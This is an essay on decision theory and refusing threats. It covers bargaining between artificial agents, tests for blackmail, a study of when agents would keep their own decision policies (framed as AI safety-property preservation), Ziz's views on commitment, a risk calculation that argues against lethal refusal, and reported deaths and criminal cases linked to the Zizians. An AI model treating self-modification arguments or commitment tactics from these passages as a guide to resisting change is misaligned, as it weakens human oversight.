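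Suppose that for every point Ann or Ben gives up, the other loses a tenth of a point. Ann starts from 6.7 each, and Ben from 5 for her and 10 for himself. Their offers meet when Ann gets about 4.6 and Ben about 6.5. This outcome is wasteful, since Ben could have had 10 without leaving Ann any worse off, but it is much better than fighting. Neither of them has a reason to exaggerate, either. If Ann had started by claiming that 8 for her and 4 for Ben was fair, she would have ended up with about 4.4.

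The difficulty is getting both sides to take part in the procedure. DiGiovanni imagines a hostile artificial agent that expects a friendly one to back down rather than fight. If the hostile agent joins, the friendly one no longer has to fear a costly war, so it may demand more. The hostile agent therefore stays out. The friendly agent could promise not to demand more than it otherwise would have, but to check that promise, the hostile agent would have to know what the friendly one would have demanded if the hostile agent had stayed out.

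Agents could also delay when their commitments become binding. Suppose both drivers have to record their commitments with a referee, who notes who came first, and they then have one minute to withdraw before the commitments bind. The second driver can make his decision depend on the first driver's, but she can't make hers depend on his. If she keeps her commitment, his condition is met and he yields. They get +1 and −1 instead of −10 each, and if they notice a better arrangement during the minute, they have time to switch to it.

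The drivers still race to be first, but a tie no longer kills them. The scheme has two weaknesses. The second driver could hold firm anyway, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. And any driver who can still throw the steering wheel out of the window can commit without the referee. The delay works only if binding oneself elsewhere is difficult or expensive, and a robber with a gun is unlikely to register her threat before making it.

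Conditional commitments are useful even without a referee. DiGiovanni gives the example of a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other player's program is identical and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate, and a CDT agent could choose to submit one. This works because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and need only a way to reach it. Ann and Ben, however, disagree about which division is right, so the problem remains even if each promises to make peace if the other accepts the right one.

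A further proposal, open-minded updatelessness, lets an agent revise his policy when he thinks of something he had never considered. He does what a wiser version of his earlier self would have committed to, while still ignoring information that would weaken his bargaining position. If Ben insisted on the Nash solution only because he had never heard of any other, he could then reconsider. DiGiovanni agrees that the proposal can prevent such foolish commitments. But if Ben knows about both solutions and still expects Ann to give way, it won't stop him from demanding 10. He and Ann still have a reason not to let their demands depend on each other's.

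An agent might do best to commit only in part. He could learn freely about the world and about bargaining in general, but put off studying what particular opponents are likely to demand until he has a good policy for dealing with them. That would limit the damage from early ignorance, although an opponent who had already committed would still have the advantage.

### What counts as a threat

A policy of refusing threats also needs a rule for recognising them. Someone who refuses every demand backed by an unwelcome alternative will refuse to pay for food, because the shop won't give it to him otherwise.

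*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a post on LessWrong, defines blackmail by comparison with a default, which is what would have happened if the person making the demand or offer had done nothing. A blackmailer leaves her target with two options that are both worse for him than the default, one of which benefits her. In ordinary trade, the default is worse for him than the deals on offer. The post points out that once someone has made a demand, the default is no longer possible, so the target can't identify it just by looking at the options he has left.

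Suppose a man will die tonight unless he pays $1,000 for a drug. In one version, he has caught a rare disease and a chemist sells the cure. In another, the seller poisoned him this morning. In both versions, he can pay and live, or refuse and die. If he is willing to pay chemists but never poisoners, his policy has to depend on how he became ill, a kind of history that Kokotajlo's bullies and cowards ignore.

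The difference depends on what we compare the demand with. The discussion under the post on blackmail suggests several baselines, which can give different verdicts:

| Demand | Compared with never having met | Compared with what she ought to do | Compared with what she would do if she thought he couldn't be influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robber wants cash at gunpoint | Threat | Threat | Threat |
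| A passer-by wants $1,000 to save a drowning child | Trade | Threat | Threat, if she would have saved the child anyway |
| A vandal who loves explosions wants $10,000 to spare a car | Threat | Threat | Trade |

None of these baselines works in every case. If the demand is compared with never having met, the passer-by may charge whatever she likes for the child's life. Her demand is wrong under the moral baseline, but using that baseline requires agreement about what people owe each other. One commenter mentions striking firefighters, whose union and employer each accuse the other of putting lives at risk.

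The last baseline seems to fit decision theory best, because it picks out harms that someone threatens only to influence the target. But it rewards cruelty, because if a poisoner can develop a real taste for poisoning people, her offer to sell the antidote counts as a trade. The target can reply that she would never have developed the taste if she hadn't expected people to pay. That seems reasonable, but he then has to know why she wants what she wants, and perhaps why she wanted to change. Another commenter doubts that it makes sense to ask what someone would do to an agent who can't respond to incentives.

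Another commenter proposes looking at what people will do if they expect the target to cooperate. Blackmailers will dig up his secrets if they expect him to pay, and traders will stock what he wants if they expect him to buy it. By this test, he should pay the chemist, because that encourages people to make medicines, and refuse the poisoner, because paying her encourages poisoning. The passer-by's case is less clear, because paying her might encourage people to patrol dangerous ponds or teach them to stop rescuing children for nothing.

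This test explains why the distinction matters to someone choosing a policy. It also requires him to predict how people will respond to that policy, and he is likely to predict badly if he commits in a hurry. If he settles on a baseline early and treats every demand below it as a threat, someone with a different baseline may see his refusal as a threat against her, just as Ann and Ben each saw the other as a bully. The post on blackmail suggests that calling something blackmail mostly expresses a feeling that one shouldn't cooperate. If so, the advice never to give in to blackmail relies mostly on an intuition that nobody has yet explained.

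### When an agent would keep its own policy

Even a policy with a good test for threats protects an agent only if the agent doesn't abandon it later. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that could change its own way of choosing would leave it unchanged. They are mainly interested in whether artificial agents would preserve their safety properties. They say an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify what that later self will do. A CDT agent doesn't trust its later self in Newcomb's problem, because it would rather become an agent that takes one box.

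Their simplest theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and so has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

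Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self, while real agents have to do some of their thinking as situations arise. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an updateless agent that chooses its response to each observation separately, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and wipes its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice has less than a one-in-three chance of being green, it will press red, and it can end up with $5 instead of $10.

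To show that this agent would also leave itself alone, they assume that:

- each self-modification changes only one response and can't force further modifications;
- forcing a response by self-modification is worth exactly as much as giving that response without it;
- the agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best one it could pick out now;
- the later response that looks best on its own is also the best one to combine with its present choice;
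- it knows what rule it will use later, though not what the rule will recommend.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues present their proofs as sketches and acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. They compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

The theorems place no condition on what the agent values. An updateless agent that wanted only to survive could satisfy their assumptions, and it would have no reason to want a pill that made it refuse threats. This counts against the claim that stable commitments need some value beyond survival. But the theorems are about agents that already choose updatelessly, and they don't show how someone who reconsiders everything when he sees a gun could become such an agent.

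The fairness assumption also matters a great deal for threats. Suppose a robber leaves a shop alone if she sees a locked safe and a sign saying that the staff can't open it, but ignores whether the shopkeeper would refuse her. If two shopkeepers would both refuse to hand over any money but only one has the safe and sign, she will threaten only the one without them, which gives him a good reason to buy a safe. An agent can do without such devices only if threateners respond to what he would do, however he came to be that way.

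The stability of a policy doesn't show that it is good, either. The agent in the theorems judges every possible modification by its starting beliefs, so it will keep a bad policy as readily as a good one. If two updateless drivers each thought there was a 5% chance that the other would commit, neither would want to change its decision procedure, and they would crash. Demski and colleagues recognise this problem. An agent with limited computing power may start with almost arbitrary beliefs because it has not yet had time to think.

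They want such an agent to use what it learns later unless it has a good reason not to, and they illustrate this with a version of the coin-toss problem. A predictor uses a biased coin, and the agent doesn't know which way it is biased. The predictor lets the agent watch some practice tosses, then makes the same offer as in the original problem on one more toss, but asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails.

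The agent should use the practice tosses in the same way that the predictor's forecast does. If she considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the coin's bias, and pay as long as the chance of heads is below 10/11. If she instead bases her payment on how often the agent would have paid across all the practice tosses it could have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay as if the coin were fair.

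The same principle would apply to the shopkeeper. Suppose he learns that a particular gang is unusually violent. If the gang bases its decision on how he would treat a gang that violent, he should choose the best policy for dealing with such gangs. If all gangs know only how often he refuses overall, his response to this one will affect how the others treat him, so he should consider them too. The principle is much harder to apply to an agent's own thinking, because a conclusion reached by reasoning doesn't arrive as a separate observation, as the result of a coin toss does. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire state of belief as the observation, but they have not yet turned this into a theorem.

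## From the thought experiments to human conduct

An artificial agent might be able to rewrite how it makes decisions, but a person who wants to refuse threats by policy has to train himself. Ziz meant *Narrative Breadcrumbs vs Grizzly Bear* partly as a guide to this training, to help people act on decision theory as well as understand it. In it, she distinguishes three ways of holding a commitment.

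### Reward, trust and conviction

Ziz borrows the psychologists' distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. A person can hold a commitment through:

- **artificial reward**, if he has taught himself to feel proud when he keeps it, like a voter who refuses blackmail out of pride in his own rationality;
- **trust**, if his intuition doesn't grasp the reasoning but lets deliberate thought take charge, as when someone switches doors in the Monty Hall problem without seeing why it helps;
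- **conviction**, if his intuition accepts the reasoning directly, as most people's does with the belief that guns work.

Ziz expects artificial reward to fail in mortal danger because it doesn't grow with the stakes. Suppose someone's pride in never giving in is worth $500 to him. That is enough to make him hold out in a dispute over a $50 parking charge, but not in a robbery at gunpoint.

To show that trust can survive danger, Ziz imagines someone sitting in a car without doors or a roof as a bear approaches. A hundred numbered boxes are on the floor, and according to a note, the key is in the box whose number is 13 times 5. The person might struggle with the multiplication but wouldn't need willpower to open box 65 first. Ziz thinks the main weakness of trust is that people who don't grasp a principle intuitively get less help from intuition in noticing where it applies.

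These are thought experiments, and Ziz offers no other evidence that people behave this way. But pride sometimes outweighs the fear of death, since men fought duels over insults for centuries.

People may also find it unusually hard to acquire conviction about refusing threats. Ziz suggests that people trust guns because they have watched them fired in films and know that guns, unlike lightsabers, are real. If a policy of refusal works, nobody makes a threat, so there is nothing to watch unless the policy fails and someone gets hurt. Ziz recognises that some principles are never vividly demonstrated, and she hopes that trust can take the place of a demonstration.

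But trust can also lead someone to act on a mistaken argument. The man would open box 65 just as readily if the note in the car were wrong. Someone who has trained himself to trust the case for refusal may act on it in a situation it doesn't cover. Ziz sees it as a weakness of artificial reward that pride gives way in front of a gun, but this also leaves the person free to notice that the argument doesn't apply, which can save his life.

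### What the later self knows

Ziz had already argued against one way of forcing oneself to keep commitments, which she called self-blackmail. She wrote commitments in a file, and as long as she had never broken one, each new entry came with the threat that breaking it would permanently end the file's power over her. She used the file to make herself work harder, dividing herself into a commander who made the decisions and a subordinate who only had to obey. After about half a year, she demanded too much of herself on too tight a deadline and the method stopped working, which she thinks improved her decisions.

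Her objection is that nobody can see everything that matters to him from one point in time. A student who can't bring himself to do what his thesis adviser wants may call this procrastination, when he has actually begun to notice that graduate school is bad for him. If he binds himself to his earlier plan, he disregards that knowledge. Ziz makes a similar complaint about Beeminder, a service that charges people money when they miss their own goals. She thinks its users are practising being blackmailed, which would be poor training for resisting extortion.

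A shopkeeper who resolves at home to refuse every robber has the same problem. When a robber comes in, the shopkeeper may see that she is drunk, or that there is a child by the door. In theory his policy could cover every such observation, but in practice he can't list them all in advance, so he has to leave some of the judgment until the robbery, when he will be frightened and looking for a reason to pay.

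Someone who had discussed the subject with Ziz in person broadly agrees with her, but sees no harm in light commitments, such as a promise to record how much nicotine one uses. For larger ones, this person suggests looking for investments that are worth making only if one follows through. Before buying a home gym, for example, a buyer should ask whether he expects to use it, and whether he would be happier if he bought and used it than if he had never bought it. If both answers are yes, he can buy the gym without making any vow. He counts the chance of wasting the money as a cost, and doesn't use it as a punishment to frighten himself into exercising.

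Some threats allow investments like this. Suppose a firm fears criminals will lock its files and demand $20,000. Without backups, losing the files would cost it $100,000, so it would pay. If it spends $2,000 on backups, restoring the files will cost only $5,000, so it will refuse. Nobody at the firm has to be brave or loyal to a past decision, because refusing now costs less than paying.

Lethal threats are different, because nothing the shopkeeper can buy will make being shot an acceptable loss. The first question is also harder for him. If he doubts that he would refuse at gunpoint, he shouldn't make plans that are good only if he refuses.

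### Conditions that real threats rarely meet

In the cases that favour refusal, the threatener accurately predicts how this particular target will respond, and she makes the threat only if the forecast suits her. The target also knows the stakes, including how accurate she is and what will happen to him if he complies or refuses. Few real situations are like this:

| Situation | Does anyone predict this person's response? | Does the threat depend on the forecast? | Does he know the stakes? |
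|---|---|---|---|
| The emperor's bear | Yes, with 99% accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Robbery by a stranger | Only roughly, from his appearance | Slightly | Poorly |
| An extortion letter sent to thousands | No | No | Poorly |
| Blackmail by someone who knows him well | Often | Often | In part |
| Arrest by the police | Sometimes, to plan the arrest | Rarely | In part |

To see how much this matters, let *a* be the chance that someone who would comply faces a threat, and *b* the chance for someone who would refuse. Let *r* be the risk of death from complying, and *R* the risk from refusing. Refusing is the safer policy only if

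*b* × *R* < *a* × *r*

Suppose, using invented figures, that handing over a wallet is fatal in one robbery in 1,000 and refusing is fatal in one in 50. Refusing is then 20 times as dangerous once a robbery is under way, so it is the safer policy only if robbers choose refusers less than a twentieth as often as compliers. To achieve that, a robber who targets people she expects to comply would have to judge more than 95% of people correctly.

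Strangers are much worse at reading people than that. The average person spots lies 54% of the time. If robbers could tell refusers from compliers only that well, they would still rob refusers 85% as often as compliers. Refusing would then be the safer policy only if refusing during a robbery were less than about 17% more dangerous than complying.

Uncertainty about the robber has a similar effect. If one robber in ten could read people perfectly and avoided refusers, while the other nine chose victims at random, being a refuser would prevent only 10% of robberies. The target would have to know that he had met the mind reader, and he couldn't learn this from being robbed, because the mind reader would have left a refuser alone.

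If the threat doesn't depend on the forecast, *a* and *b* are equal and cancel out. Refusing is then safer only if *R* is smaller than *r*, which is the comparison a CDT agent makes with the gun in front of him. FDT and updateless choice recommend the same thing as CDT here, which is to do whatever is safest now. So none of these theories gives a person who wants to live a reason to accept death when he meets an ordinary robber. He may still be willing to die to protect his child, but his reason for that comes from what he values.

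Police encounters fit the formal cases even less well. An officer who orders someone to surrender threatens to use force if he refuses, but she has usually stopped him because of something she saw or because a court issued a warrant, and she would have done so whatever she expected him to do. If she expects him to resist, she is more likely to bring other officers than to leave him alone, which makes the encounter more dangerous. In the bear case, by contrast, an expectation of refusal prevents the danger.

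Under FDT, a person's decision settles only his own actions and those of people who reason the same way. If only one person in a million reasons that way, their resistance won't change how the police behave, even if universal resistance would lead to fewer arrests. Someone who submits to an unjust arrest can also challenge it in court later, which he can't do if he is killed resisting.

In the formal cases, refusing means only declining a demand, so the argument does not support attacking an officer or anyone else. Ziz's later suggestion that vengeance is the natural example of TDT goes well beyond this argument.

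The argument is much stronger when a blackmailer knows her target well and threatens to embarrass him. She can often guess whether he would pay, and he will be alive to benefit if she and others learn that he won't pay.

### Claims that the reasoning has cost lives

A writer in the online community that developed these theories claims that FDT has a dangerous flaw that has led several people to kill themselves or get themselves killed. The writer illustrates the flaw with the lethal version of the mechanical blackmail. According to this account, people who take FDT's verdict in that case seriously may start to see themselves as beings spread across many worlds, and their own deaths can then seem like a worthwhile sacrifice for some greater whole.

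FDT doesn't imply this, because an agent can compare alternatives without believing they exist anywhere. As one reader pointed out in reply, the other worlds are just shorthand for conditional probabilities.

People could still be harmed by misunderstanding FDT, but it is hard to tell whether anyone has been. Readers asked for details and for a reason to blame FDT rather than drugs or other people's influence, which might also explain what had happened. The writer replied that each case followed the same pattern and offered to share documents privately, but preferred not to name anyone. The writer also conceded that they couldn't be certain FDT was the only cause.

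Another reader thought the deaths more likely showed that emotionally powerful ideas can hurt people who are already unstable. A third blamed the habit of treating perfect predictors as typical of the real world. In a separate discussion, someone recalls that an acquaintance who died by suicide had taken timeless decision theory unusually seriously. That is some evidence of a connection, but people in distress may also be drawn to ideas that seem to justify what they already feel.

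The claim is unproven, because suicide rarely has a single cause and nobody outside the group can check cases without names or details. But warning readers would be reasonable even if the risk were small, since the theory gives them so little reason to refuse a lethal threat in real life. The writer's remedy is to care about oneself enough that planning to die for a policy seems cruel.

### The violence linked to people around Ziz

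A separate dispute concerns whether these ideas contributed to the violence linked to the group that outsiders call the Zizians. The Associated Press reported in *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) that the group has ties to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and someone later killed the landlord. The parents of Michelle Zajko, another member, died in Pennsylvania. A US border agent and another member died in a shooting in Vermont in January 2025. Seven people were in jail in three states in February 2026, and none had yet stood trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*.

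In the Vermont case, prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of opening fire on border agents during a traffic stop. She has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers dispute the official account (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). In September the two sides were still exchanging evidence (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*), and the judge set the next hearing for 23 November.

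In June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents. The district attorney said his office had no "smoking gun" but had collected many pieces of evidence over several years, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. Zajko had earlier written that she was innocent.

Authorities have described Ziz, whose surname is LaSota, as the group's apparent leader. Prosecutors haven't charged her over any of the deaths, and she has pleaded not guilty to a federal gun charge (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that she would represent herself in that case.

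Some people familiar with Ziz's writing complain that press reports leave out her decision theory. They suggest that someone who believed resistance deters arrests might fight the police even with no chance of winning. Mojave's claim that the group considers surrender invalid supports this suggestion. But a belief that could explain an act may not have caused it. In the Vermont case, the two sides disagree about what happened, so it is too early to say why anyone fired.

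Gwen Danielson, who founded a housing project with Ziz and left Ziz's circle in March 2022, rejects the idea that Ziz's philosophy led to the killings. In *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz's character*, she calls what happened horrifying but argues that the deaths contradict Ziz's beliefs as she understood them. She says Ziz aimed her hardest positions at a rare kind of person who wants to destroy the world, and that people can apply any set of ideals badly.

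Danielson no longer shares Ziz's philosophy, and traces most of its mistakes to a cynical view of human nature. In her account, Ziz lost faith in the police and in people she had trusted, until she could imagine trusting only some vegans. If that is right, decision theory may have mattered less than a belief that almost everyone else was an enemy. But Danielson is an old friend defending Ziz's character. She had no contact with the group when the deaths occurred, and admits that she can only speculate about them.
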